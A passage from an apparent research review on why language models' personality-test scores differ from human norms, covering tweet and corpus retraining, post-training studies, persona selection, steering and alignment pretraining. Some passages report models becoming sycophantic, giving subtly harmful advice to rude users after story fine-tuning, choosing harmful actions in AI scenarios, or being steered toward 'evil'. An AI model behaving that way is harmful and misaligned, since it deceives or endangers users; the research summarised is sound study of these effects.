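Measuring a corpus can suggest how it should shift a model's score, but researchers have to change the training text to test whether it does. Xing and colleagues collected tweets for this purpose and used them to give four small, already post-trained models further next-token training on 1.22 million tokens. One version of each model was trained on popular tweets (under 30 tokens, with over 500 likes, shares and replies), and a control version on the same quantity of long tweets that nobody had responded to. The researchers then instruction-tuned both versions on 5,000 general examples, because the tweets had damaged the models' ability to follow instructions. The baseline models got the same instruction tuning but no tweets.

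The researchers measured personality with TRAIT, a test in which a model chooses what to do in described situations and receives scores from 0 to 100.

| Model | Psychopathy: baseline | Control tweets | Popular tweets | Agreeableness: baseline | Control tweets | Popular tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 84.8 | 84.7 | 82.0 |
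| Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 55.9 | 81.8 | 79.2 |

Popular tweets explain only part of the rise in Llama's psychopathy score. Training on the control tweets alone, which were long, calm and rarely insulting, raised the score from 2.2 to 39.7, about half of the total rise. The extra instruction tuning can't explain this increase by itself, because the baseline had it too. A likelier explanation is that Meta's post-training had kept the score low, and that training on raw text partly reversed that effect.

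The safety tests support this. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, Llama's risk score rose from 61.4 to 68.0 after training on the control tweets and to 75.2 after training on an equal quantity of ordinary web text, another control. Xing and colleagues report reasoning, memory and safety results for the web text but no personality scores, so it is unclear whether any further training raises psychopathy or only training on tweets does.

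I would not expect this explanation to cover everything, and some of the numbers resist it.

Lost post-training is probably not the full explanation, because it should raise psychopathy and risk together. When the researchers instead had GPT-4o-mini sort the tweets by quality, training on the thoughtful control tweets raised Llama's AdvBench risk to 83.8 but its psychopathy only to 25.8. Training on the long control tweets left agreeableness unchanged and lowered narcissism from 33.5 to 21.9, whereas losing a trained "nice" manner should have lowered agreeableness and raised narcissism.

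The difference between the popular and control tweets is better evidence about content, because both versions of each model had the same amount of training. For Llama, the difference in psychopathy is 36 points. But the popular tweets were short as well as angry, and their shortness may explain much of that difference. When the researchers varied one property at a time, short tweets gave an AdvBench risk of 89.8, against 61.2 for long ones, while popular tweets gave 71.2, against 64.8 for unpopular ones. Llama may have learned hostility from the popular tweets, or their shortness may have removed more of its post-training.

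Mixing the two kinds of tweet gave inconclusive results. With popular tweets making up 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100 per cent of the text, Llama's psychopathy scores were 39.7, 39.3, 29.4, 74.1 and 75.7. The score was lower with an even mixture than with no popular tweets, and nearly all of the rise came between 50 and 80 per cent. Agreeableness fell steadily from 75.3 to 64.3, which is much closer to the pattern expected if the tweets' content caused the change.

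None of Alibaba's three Qwen models showed anything like Llama's rise in psychopathy, but all three scored two or three points lower on agreeableness after training on popular tweets than after training on control tweets. This drop is small, but because it appears in all four models, it is a more believable effect of content than Llama's 75.7 on psychopathy.

### Training a model on eleven kinds of text

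Wang and colleagues started from the base version of Llama-3-8B, which had no post-training that retraining could erase. They set the quantity of text at about 68.6 million tokens, the size of their smallest source, the classic books of Project Gutenberg. That is over fifty times as much text as the tweets, but the scores changed much less. The table gives the original model's scores on the 1-to-5 scale and the lowest and highest scores among the eleven retrained versions.

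| Trait | Original | Lowest version | Highest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.13 | 2.77 (court opinions) | 3.27 (medical papers and Wikipedia) |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 2.93 (classic books and Wikipedia) | 3.46 (medical papers and Wikipedia) |
| Extraversion | 3.33 | 2.91 (two mixtures with computer code) | 3.16 (classic books; medical papers and Wikipedia) |
| Agreeableness | 3.07 | 2.86 (court opinions) | 3.14 (scientific papers and mathematics) |
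| Neuroticism | 3.14 | 2.75 (classic books) | 3.15 (medical papers and Wikipedia) |

Court opinions, novels and computer code all lowered extraversion, so the cause may be something the mixtures share, such as further training of any kind. The study had no control for this. A twelfth version, trained on a fresh sample of general text, would have shown how much of the fall came from further training alone.

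The sources don't have consistent effects either. The model trained on Wikipedia and medical papers scored highest on conscientiousness, and the one trained on Wikipedia and classic books scored lowest. Either the sources interact in some way nobody has described, or two training runs on similar text can produce quite different models. With only one model per mixture, it's impossible to tell which.

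The paper also makes the more ambitious claim that there is a "causal link" between style and personality. To explain trait shifts they had already observed, Wang and colleagues measured five features of style in a 200,000-token sample from each mixture and proposed a trait that each feature should affect. Readers can use the published figures to check these proposals across all eleven mixtures.

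| Feature of the text | Proposed effect | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences that are commands | Higher extraversion | −0.32 |
| Variety of vocabulary | Higher openness | −0.13 |
| Average sentence length | Higher conscientiousness | 0.34 |
| Variation in sentiment between sentences | Higher neuroticism | −0.32 |
| Impersonal rather than personal pronouns | Lower agreeableness | −0.09 |

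With eleven mixtures, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.6 in either direction to pass the usual significance test. None of the five correlations is close to that, and three have the wrong sign. Classic books had the most variable sentiment and produced the lowest neuroticism score.

Wang and colleagues add explanations for other failed predictions, as they did for the mathematicians' "we". For instance, personal pronouns should have made the version trained on technical forums agreeable, but it scored only 2.88 on agreeableness. They suggest that "I" and "you" are "transactional" on such forums, where people mostly correct one another's errors.

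Because the researchers chose the training texts themselves, they can reasonably claim that further training on different texts causes different scores. But they never varied the style features separately, so their results don't show that any particular feature affects the scores. Court opinions, for example, differ from novels in subject, vocabulary, layout and much else besides sentence length. Testing the effect of commands would require rewriting the same documents with more or fewer commands, training a model on each version and comparing the scores.

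Both experiments show that the content of text can move a model's scores, but not that it produced the deviations in GPT-4 or any other deployed model. Their questionnaires have no honesty-humility scale, so neither experiment tested GPT-4's largest deviation on the HEXACO. The biggest change among Wang and colleagues' versions was 0.42 points, about a third of the gap between GPT-4's honesty-humility score at temperature 1 and the human norm. The tweets moved Llama's psychopathy score much further, but away from the mild, unthreatening profile that Barua and colleagues had set out to explain.

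## The case that post-training causes the deviations

Llama's psychopathy score rose after training on inoffensive tweets, which suggests that Meta's post-training had lowered it. Under the post-training account, deviations in general have the same cause. Base models would score somewhere near the human norm, and post-training would move them away from it.

OpenAI presumably never graded GPT-4 on its answers to the HEXACO personality questionnaire, so a post-training explanation has to show how training on ordinary conversations could change the model's scores.

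### How training on conversations could move a questionnaire score

Instruction tuning uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but the people or models that write its example answers seldom boast, sulk or manipulate in them. A model can therefore lower its loss across these examples by making patient, even-tempered text more probable in the assistant's replies. When a personality questionnaire is given in a chat window, the digit the model answers with is also an assistant's reply, so the same training can affect it.

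Preference training works with ratings. In its standard form, the developer looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $r(y)$ is the rating of a reply $y$, $\pi_0$ is the model before preference training, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from it. The solution is

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_z \pi_0(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}}$$

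So each reply's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its rating, then divided by the denominator so that the probabilities add up to one.

A moderate factor can produce a large deviation. In the invented example used earlier, answers 1 to 5 have probabilities 0.10, 0.20, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.15, and the mean is 3.25. If 5 is the most honest answer and preference training doubled the odds of each answer against the one below it, the mean would rise to 4.08. Quadrupling the odds would raise it to 4.51, almost exactly GPT-4's honesty-humility score at temperature 1.

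Raters don't score the digits a model gives as questionnaire answers, so any effect of post-training on those answers has to come from generalisation. If raters keep preferring replies that admit a mistake to replies that hide it, training makes such admissions more likely. A network uses the same weights for everything it writes, so a change that makes admissions more likely in one conversation will tend to make them more likely in others. The same change could plausibly lead the model to disagree with a questionnaire statement about flattering the boss to get a promotion.

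Further training can change questionnaire answers. *More Than Just Style* (2026) describes four models trained towards either Feeling or Thinking, a pair of categories from Myers-Briggs tests. In all four models, training towards Feeling raised the share of Feeling answers, by 9 to 20 percentage points, and training towards Thinking lowered it, by 4 to 24 points. These shifts appeared without any personality instruction in the prompt. But the training targeted this trait, so the result doesn't establish that ordinary assistant training has the same effect.

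### The character that developers want

Developers now publish descriptions of the character they are trying to produce. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models, and plays "a crucial role" in their training. In a summary, Anthropic says its central aim is for Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent" with high standards of honesty. Fortune (2026) highlighted a passage in which the company says it cares about Claude's "psychological security".

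OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised it around five values in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty here means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The update also removes much of the detailed style guidance. In February 2025, OpenAI had described the model's default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful", and *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents, mentions "rational optimism" among the traits the Model Spec covered.

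A model that fit these descriptions would probably score high on agreeableness and low on depression, neuroticism and Machiavellianism. It should also score fairly high on honesty-humility, although that HEXACO trait matches the descriptions less closely than its name suggests. The trait includes modesty about one's status and a lack of interest in wealth, and a model could be scrupulous about its uncertainty without either. The published aims give no reason to expect GPT-4's moderate anxiety, so if post-training caused it, it must have been a side effect.

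The documents are weaker evidence about GPT-4, because OpenAI released the first Model Spec in May 2024, more than a year after its technical report on GPT-4. Developers also don't always get the character they ask for. *SpecEval* recounts that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, against OpenAI's specification. Post-training could therefore cause a deviation that no one wanted. A score that matches a developer's wishes may also have been present before post-training, so comparisons of the same model before and after post-training matter more than statements of intent.

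### TRAIT scores before and after post-training

In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) introduced TRAIT, the test that Xing and colleagues later gave to their tweet-trained models. They started from 71 statements in two human questionnaires, one for the Big Five and one for the Dark Triad. They used GPT-4 to expand these into 1,600 descriptions of behaviour, and then into 8,000 scenarios using a large database of everyday situations. In one scenario, somebody walks to clear their mind, but inviting friends makes the walks social instead of peaceful, and the question is what they should do.

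The model chooses among four options, two typical of a person high on the trait and two typical of a person low on it. In the walking example, maintaining the social walks counts as high extraversion and starting solo walks counts as low. The researchers present the options in two arrangements, average each option's probability across them, and take the most probable option as the model's choice. The score is the percentage of scenarios in which the model chooses a "high" option. Two people with training in psychology correctly guessed the intended level for 97.5 per cent of 200 sampled items.

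Five post-trained models averaged 78.3 on agreeableness, compared with 66.7 for four base models. They averaged 9.3 on the Dark Triad, compared with 27.0 for the base models. They also scored higher on conscientiousness (91.0 against 81.7) and lower on extraversion (32.8 against 46.9) and openness (56.3 against 67.8).

The post-training account predicts this difference, but some of it may come from ability or from the companies' different pretraining data. The post-trained group included GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a Claude model, and the base group had no counterparts to them. The detailed scores in the paper's appendix allow a fairer comparison, between each open model and its own post-trained version. The scores below are averages over three wordings of the prompt.

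| Base model and post-trained version | Agreeableness | Psychopathy | Openness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B → Llama2-7B-chat | 53.2 → 76.2 | 48.1 → 21.4 | 69.2 → 60.4 | 33.9 → 38.9 |
| Gemma-2B → Gemma-2B-instruct | 58.5 → 70.5 | 46.4 → 29.8 | 66.5 → 70.4 | 29.2 → 32.3 |
| OLMo-7B → OLMo-7B-instruct | 55.7 → 66.7 | 60.1 → 39.2 | 56.7 → 62.1 | 40.2 → 33.2 |
| Llama3-8B → Llama3-8B-instruct | 71.5 → 76.6 | 16.9 → 10.6 | 74.9 → 57.7 | 21.7 → 35.8 |
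| Mistral-7B → Mistral-7B-SFT | 73.8 → 73.7 | 11.9 → 1.8 | 70.6 → 64.6 | 18.2 → 23.1 |

Psychopathy scores fell in all five pairs, and agreeableness scores rose in four. Both models in a pair had the same pretraining, so post-training must have caused these changes, apart from any that are noise.

The size of the changes is weaker evidence for the account. A model that picks options at random scores 50 on TRAIT, and the three base models that changed most on agreeableness started close to that, at 53.2, 58.5 and 55.7. Their psychopathy scores were also near 50. These models may have had no leaning towards callousness and just been poor at multiple-choice questions until instruction tuning taught them the format.

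Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B were evidently not answering at random, and both were already fairly agreeable as base models. Llama3-8B's agreeableness score was 21.5 points above chance before post-training and 26.6 points above chance afterwards, while Mistral-7B's did not change. Pretraining therefore supplied most or all of the agreeable profile in these two models, as the stronger version of the text account predicts. The average gap of 11.6 points between the two groups doesn't show this pattern, although two small models from 2023 and 2024 can't settle the question.

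### Instruction tuning against preference training

Lee and colleagues also followed one model through both stages of post-training. Tulu2-7B-SFT is Llama2-7B after instruction tuning on a dataset called Tulu2Mix. Tulu2-7B-DPO is the same model after additional preference training on UltraFeedback, a collection of rated replies. (DPO, direct preference optimisation, aims at the solution given above but skips the step of building a separate model to predict ratings.)

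| Trait | Change after instruction tuning | Further change after preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | +22.9 | +0.6 |
| Conscientiousness | +10.4 | −0.8 |
| Extraversion | −22.9 | +1.6 |
| Neuroticism | −16.5 | +2.7 |
| Openness | −8.2 | −0.1 |
| Psychopathy | −49.8 | −1.4 |
| Machiavellianism | −35.4 | +0.6 |
| Narcissism | −37.7 | +0.2 |

Instruction tuning accounted for nearly all of the change in scores. However, the figures come from a single wording of the prompt, and some depend heavily on it. Averaged over all three wordings, psychopathy fell by 35.4 points instead of 49.8, while the rise in agreeableness was almost the same. The changes are also measured from the Llama2-7B base model, whose scores on several traits were near random.

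To find out why the scores moved, the researchers trained a classifier on TRAIT and used it to label the training data as typical of high or low scorers on each trait. In Tulu2Mix, the more common label matched the direction of the score change for seven of the eight traits. The exception was narcissism, where "high" text was slightly more common but the score fell by 37.7 points. In UltraFeedback, the preferred and rejected replies hardly differed on any trait, and the scores hardly moved.

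If each match were a coin toss, seven or more out of eight would happen about 3.5 per cent of the time. But the traits tend to move together, with a model that becomes more agreeable usually becoming less psychopathic too, so the result is weaker evidence than that figure suggests. The sizes of the changes don't match the imbalances in the data either. Openness had by far the most lopsided data but fell by only 8.2 points, whereas Machiavellianism fell by 35.4 points on almost perfectly balanced data. A better test would be to tune the same base model on versions of Tulu2Mix with different balances.

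Preference training had a larger effect on another model in the appendix that went through both stages, Mistral-7B-SFT, which became Zephyr-7B-DPO. The training raised its neuroticism from 23.1 to 40.0 and lowered its agreeableness from 73.7 to 67.2. Neuroticism rose with every wording of the prompt, by 12, 18 and 21 points. This fits Barua and colleagues' conjecture that GPT-4's anxiety was a side effect of OpenAI's engineering, although the paper reporting the Zephyr results doesn't identify what in the model's training was responsible.

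Even for Tulu, preference training greatly increased refusals on a conventional questionnaire, the human Big Five. Averaged over three wordings, the instruction-tuned version refused 55 per cent of the items, and the preference-trained version refused 98 per cent. The typical reason given was that an AI has no personal experiences or emotions, much as in GPT-4's refusals. So preference training affected how the model handled a questionnaire that the training presumably didn't target, but the effect was on whether the model answered.

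### Conflicting results on openness

*The Personality Illusion* compares six newer base models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families with their instruction-tuned versions, using an ordinary self-report questionnaire for the Big Five. Each model answered every item three times under each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures, giving 27 answers per item. The tuned models scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism. Extraversion and conscientiousness did not differ significantly.

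The paper's figures for these differences, such as 1.5 standard deviations for openness, are rounded coefficients from a logistic regression, not gaps between average scores. The regression uses a set of trait scores to estimate whether a base or a tuned model produced them. The coefficient for openness was 1.48, so if openness is one standard deviation higher and the other traits are equal, the odds that the scores came from a tuned model are about 4.4 times as high ($e^{1.48}$). The standard deviations are those of the models' scores, not people's, so the coefficients can't be read as deviations from a human norm.

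The directions of the changes are more useful, and two of them conflict with TRAIT's results. After post-training, openness was lower in three of the five pairs in the table above, including both pairs whose base model was clearly not guessing, and neuroticism was higher in four. Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B appear in both studies, so the choice of models probably doesn't fully explain the conflict.

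The two tests are very different, though. On the self-report questionnaire, respondents rate whether they are original and come up with new ideas, and an assistant trained to be useful has good reason to agree. In TRAIT, the model gives advice. In one openness scenario, a visitor to a country fair asks how to spend the time, and the options include a hands-on craft workshop and the food stalls that everyone recommends. An assistant trained to give safe, practical advice may well suggest the food stalls. Post-training could thus raise openness on one test and lower it on the other without the model behaving inconsistently, but it would then be hard to say which result is the effect on "openness".

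*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) found a similar mismatch for values. In four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, post-training shifted one profile of the models' values in a consistent direction but didn't reliably shift their answers to a standard values questionnaire the same way.

Post-training also significantly reduced the variation in self-report scores for every Big Five trait except agreeableness. The size of the reduction is unclear, since the text of the paper gives 40 per cent and a figure caption gives 60 to 66 per cent. One would expect a reduction if the base models had been answering partly at random. A model that begins to answer consistently will move away from the middle of the scale on most traits, so some of the apparent change in personality may just reflect less random answering.

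### Predicting what people do

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychological experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. Each transcript contains the instructions and what the participant saw and did. In one experiment, people pressed one key if a compound such as "seaplane" was a real word and another if it was not.

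The researchers measured how much probability each model gave to people's actual responses. Base models did better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average disadvantage was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for those trained to reason step by step. These effects are small but have grown with newer models. In Alibaba's Qwen series, the disadvantage from instruction tuning was 0.02 for Qwen2, 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. Over the same generations, the base models became better at predicting people's responses.

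Post-training must have changed which response some models gave the highest probability, because the models predicted people's most common responses less accurately afterwards. If post-training only made models more decisive, it would act like a lower temperature and leave each model's most likely answer unchanged. Binz and colleagues point out that such a model would predict people's most common responses at least as accurately as before.

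The effect also depends on what the post-training contains. Centaur, a model tuned on human responses from part of the collection, predicted people better than its base model did, even on tasks it had not seen (by 0.28 standard deviations on average). Training a model to be a helpful and correct assistant apparently makes it less human, though further training in itself does not. The largest losses in predicting people were in reasoning, where people make characteristic mistakes that developers try to remove from models, and in experiments on language.

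These results support the general claim that post-training makes models less like people, including recent models, but they provide little evidence about personality. A model can become worse at predicting people because it has become more honest or because it no longer falls for trick questions, and the average loss doesn't distinguish between these causes.

### Where base models stand relative to people

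To attribute a deviation to post-training, one needs to know that the base model didn't already have it. None of these comparisons establishes that.

TRAIT has no human norm, so its results can't show whether post-training moves models away from human scores or towards them. Base models chose a Dark Triad option in 27.0 per cent of scenarios and post-trained models in 9.3 per cent. Post-training would have created a deviation if people averaged 27 per cent, but removed one if they averaged 9. The self-report comparison could in principle use a human norm, since people take the same questionnaire, but its regression only compares base models with tuned ones.

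Base models' answers may not be a reliable test of the post-training account. If the models guess, as they did on the census questions, their scores will be near the human average. The account predicts the same scores, so guessing would seem to support it even if it were wrong.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that instruction tuning changed the census answers without making them reliably more human. The tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, which suggests that the questions' content had begun to affect them, but their preference for the option labelled A was about as strong as before. Tuning clearly brought the answers closer to the census only in the largest models. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to a uniform guess on only 6 of the 25 questions. The researchers suggest that the shift towards liberal opinions that Santurkar's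 team had found after training with human feedback could be an artefact of biases such as the preference for A.

Psych-201 suggests that base models can do better than this when the prompt contains more information. A transcript includes the task and a series of one person's earlier responses, whereas a census question gives no information about the respondent. Binz and colleagues found that adding details about the participant, such as age, nationality and education, made almost no difference to how well models predicted individuals. If the earlier responses explain the improvement, a base model should answer a personality questionnaire more coherently when its previous answers are in the prompt than when each statement is presented separately.

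The developers of some open models, such as Olmo 3, have released versions from different stages of training. Researchers could test whether post-training causes the deviations by giving each version the complete HEXACO-100 many times at temperature 1. This questionnaire measures honesty-humility, which neither TRAIT nor the Big Five questionnaire includes. Its reversed statements would also help identify guessing, because a model that answers at random averages 3 on both ordinary and reversed statements, while a respondent with a consistent character who agrees with the ordinary ones will disagree with the reversed ones. If a base version answered consistently and scored near 3.3 on honesty-humility, and the score rose sharply after instruction tuning, the post-training account would have the evidence it now lacks.

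## The case that the model plays a character learned from text

Testing each version of Olmo 3 would show when a deviation appears, but not why training on everyday conversations should move several traits at once, including some that no developer asked for. The character account's explanation is that a model learns to imitate many speakers, and post-training makes one of them, a helpful assistant, far more probable than the rest, so a questionnaire given in a chat window measures that assistant's personality.

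### From simulators to persona selection

*Simulators*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, gives an early version of the idea. The blog Astral Codex Ten dates it to September 2022, just before ChatGPT was released. Janus distinguishes the simulator, the trained network, from the simulacra, the characters in the text it generates. The network is more like a law of physics than a person, since it can continue either a swindler's letter or a sincere confession. Janus's "prediction orthogonality thesis" holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill up to its own, so better prediction does not make the characters nicer.

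If that is right, a base model has no single personality for a questionnaire to measure. Its answers depend on who seems to be speaking, and a bare list of statements gives few clues about who that is. Base models gave near-uniform answers to census questions, which fits this view, though poor comprehension would explain those answers equally well.

Marks and colleagues, who claim no originality for the idea, put it in terms of probabilities. Pretraining leaves the model with a distribution over characters, or personas, that the assistant might turn out to be. Each post-training example then works as evidence about which one it is. In symbols, if $c$ is a character and the examples pair requests $x_i$ with replies $y_i$,

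$$P(c\mid\text{training})\propto P(c)\prod_i P(y_i\mid x_i,c)$$

Those replies shift probability toward the characters who would probably have given them. The model's answer to a new question is then an average over characters, weighted by their probabilities, much like Argyle's formula for types of writer. The prompt is further evidence, so it can change the weights again.

An invented example shows how large a deviation this could produce. Suppose one speaker in a hundred in the pretraining text is a scrupulous adviser who would score 4.5 on honesty-humility, and the others average 3.3. The overall average is 3.31. Now suppose the adviser is twice as likely as the other speakers to write each training reply. After ten replies, the odds that the model is playing the adviser rise from 1:99 to about 10:1, and its expected score is 4.39. This can happen even if none of the replies concern flattery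 or greed and the average score in the pretraining text matches the human norm.

Marks and colleagues don't claim that the assistant is the same in every context or that its character explains everything a model does. They also think that reading post-training literally as an update on evidence is probably too strong, and the example relies on that literal reading.

### The assistant among other characters

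The account predicts that a model's personality scores will differ from human norms, because the people who give patient, competent help in books and on websites are not a random sample of humanity, and they usually behave at their best while helping.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, compared the assistant with other characters inside three post-trained models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, such as editor, gamer, oracle and ghost. In each role, the model answered 240 questions under five differently worded instructions. The researchers recorded the activations, the numbers a network computes at each token, and averaged them so that each role became a point in a high-dimensional space. They did the same for the model's ordinary answers, given without an assigned role.

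Then they looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models it ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards, to roles such as evaluator, analyst and consultant. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the ordinary assistant was 0.03 from the consultant end. It was much less extreme on the next nine directions, where it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end.

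The details resemble GPT-4's questionnaire profile. In both Gemma and Llama, the narcissist was among the roles least like the assistant. The traits most like the assistant included calm and conscientious in Gemma, and patient, diplomatic and generous in Llama. But the distance is measured against a list of roles, including ghosts and leviathans, that the researchers drew up with an AI model's help. An ordinary accountant might be just as close to the consultants' end, so the 0.03 figure doesn't measure distance from a human norm.

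Another experiment gives more direct evidence about the role of text. Lu and colleagues took the assistant's direction from post-trained models and added it to the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, a technique called steering. They did this while the base models continued phrases such as "I would describe myself as". The speakers in the continuations became more agreeable, using words like "friendly" and "kind". When the phrase was "My job is to", the jobs shifted towards therapy and consulting. Gemma's speakers also became less extraverted and less neurotic, while Llama's became less open.

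So in base models, the direction that later marks the assistant is already associated with an agreeable kind of person. Some of the side effects of steering also match the TRAIT study, where post-trained models were less extraverted and less open than base models. The match is loose because extraversion and openness each fell in only one of the two steered models, and Gemma's fall in neuroticism conflicts with the results for most of the TRAIT pairs.

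### Trait directions before and after post-training

The persona selection model implies that traits exist inside the network before post-training begins. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) tested this for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour, using 17 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B.

At each checkpoint they gave the model a description of a character ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm...") and a situation, such as finding a neighbour's wallet, and let it continue. They did the same with a description of the opposite character. A second model filtered out continuations that were incoherent or failed to show the intended trait. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two sets,

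$$v=\bar h_{\text{trait}}-\bar h_{\text{opposite}}$$

The researchers then added a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model answered neutral questions. A judge model scored the trait in the answers from 0 to 100, with and without the addition.

Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the finished assistant, although the vectors changed a good deal during pretraining. The cosine similarity between the earliest and final pretraining vectors was only about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The evil trait reached nearly its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, but humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

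The results mostly held in a second model, Apertus-8B. However, vectors for evil extracted before the model had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume". Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that post-training reuses the trait directions formed in pretraining and does not erase them. An assistant can still be pushed towards evil, but this doesn't show how its default personality arose, and a direction for one trait isn't a whole character. The study also didn't measure honesty-humility or any questionnaire scores.

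### Training on stories about people

If the assistant is one character among many, text about other people might change it, and some people should affect it more than others. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested both ideas by training two post-trained models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6, on thousands of short synthetic stories whose characters were all human. In each training example, a user asked for a story and the assistant replied with one, so nothing in the example described the assistant.

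In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 stories, 100 of which showed a helpful person giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The model then gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations where a simulated user was rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. After training on harmless stories alone, the rate with rude users was 0.9 per cent.

Another experiment comes closer to what a questionnaire measures. Its stories hinted through posture and gesture that a character liked or disliked working on spreadsheets, but the character never said so and always gave good advice. When Kimi-K2.6 later had to choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional-support task, it picked the spreadsheet task 66 per cent of the time after stories about characters who liked spreadsheets, 43 per cent after neutral stories, and 16 per cent after stories about characters who disliked them.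 The preference also spread to puzzles, which had not appeared in the stories. A model can thus turn an attitude that a text only implies into a stated preference of its assistant.

The researchers next mixed equal numbers of stories about helpful and dismissive characters, and gave each group its own arbitrary habit. When told not to do something, helpful characters might start talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows. The assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50 per cent of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10 per cent. If it reflected the average of its text, it should have picked up both about equally. Swapping the bees and crows between the groups ruled out the possibility that one habit was easier to learn. When the researchers instructed the same models to be dismissive, the dismissive characters' habit became the more common one.

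Resemblance could also be less obvious. Habits of characters with mugs or sweatshirts from elite universities appeared in 49.6 per cent of conversations, compared with 21.7 per cent when the items came from other universities. Both groups' stories were drawn from the same set, with the university's name filled in at the end.

These results count heavily against the simple text account, in which every writer or character contributes in proportion to their share of the words. They are also a problem for the persona selection model, as *Story Imprinting* points out. A third-person story about someone called Alex is not evidence about who the assistant is, so by the formula above it should hardly change the assistant. Pretraining text also contains no familiar type of person who answers prohibitions with facts about bees. The researchers prefer the explanation that the model carries patterns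 over between situations it represents in similar ways. This explanation keeps the claim that the assistant overlaps with human characters, but drops the idea that the model chooses from a fixed set of characters.

How much this matters in real training is uncertain. The transfer was substantially weaker when the researchers trained a base model on the stories diluted with ordinary pretraining text.

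### Changing what the text says about AI

An assistant is also an AI, and human text contains many descriptions of AIs. *Alignment Pretraining* varied that part of the text by pretraining four models of 6.9 billion parameters on different data. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

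All four models then answered questions in which they were told they were an AI and had to choose between a responsible action and a harmful but tempting one. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in one set of questions but not those in a held-out set. The table gives the percentage of harmful choices. The last column is for the first set of questions after all four models received the same post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

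| Pretraining text | Base model | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9 | 6 | 9 |

Adding documents about well-behaved AIs to the training text had the effect expected if the model plays a character learned from text. The effect was large given that the documents made up only 1 per cent of the text. It extended to scenarios they had not covered and persisted through post-training.

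The third row is harder to explain, because after post-training, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs throughout pretraining made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Marks and colleagues cite the study as showing that such documents make the finished assistant worse, but that happened only when the researchers added them near the end of pretraining, which led to harmful choices about 42 per cent of the time. Marks and colleagues also recommend stories with good role models, but public-domain novels rewritten to include a cheerful, loyal AI helped little, and much less than the documents about specific decisions. Some of these differences may be chance, since the researchers did only one training run per mixture.

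Personality scores changed much less than the choices did. On TRAIT, the base models barely differed on the Big Five. Training on text about well-behaved AIs lowered Machiavellianism and psychopathy compared with ordinary text, but post-training removed most of the effect on the Dark Triad. The filtered model's base scores were closer to chance than the others', and the researchers suggest that it had learned little about how an AI should behave. If so, text about AI supplies some of the personality that a base model gives to "an AI". Changing how that text portrayed AIs in dangerous situations had little effect on ordinary traits.

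Models newer than GPT-4 present a further complication, because the web now contains a lot of writing about and by chatbots. A base model may therefore learn an assistant character from its pretraining text. If a base model is unusually polite, the cause could be a company's post-training of an earlier chatbot.

### Two senses of "explained by human text"

Barua and colleagues' question about GPT-4's honesty and humility can mean two things. Text might explain a score by giving the model what it needs to produce it, such as a concept of modesty and many examples of modest people. Or text might determine the score, so that anyone who knew the text well enough could predict the number. On the character account, text explains the score only in the first sense.

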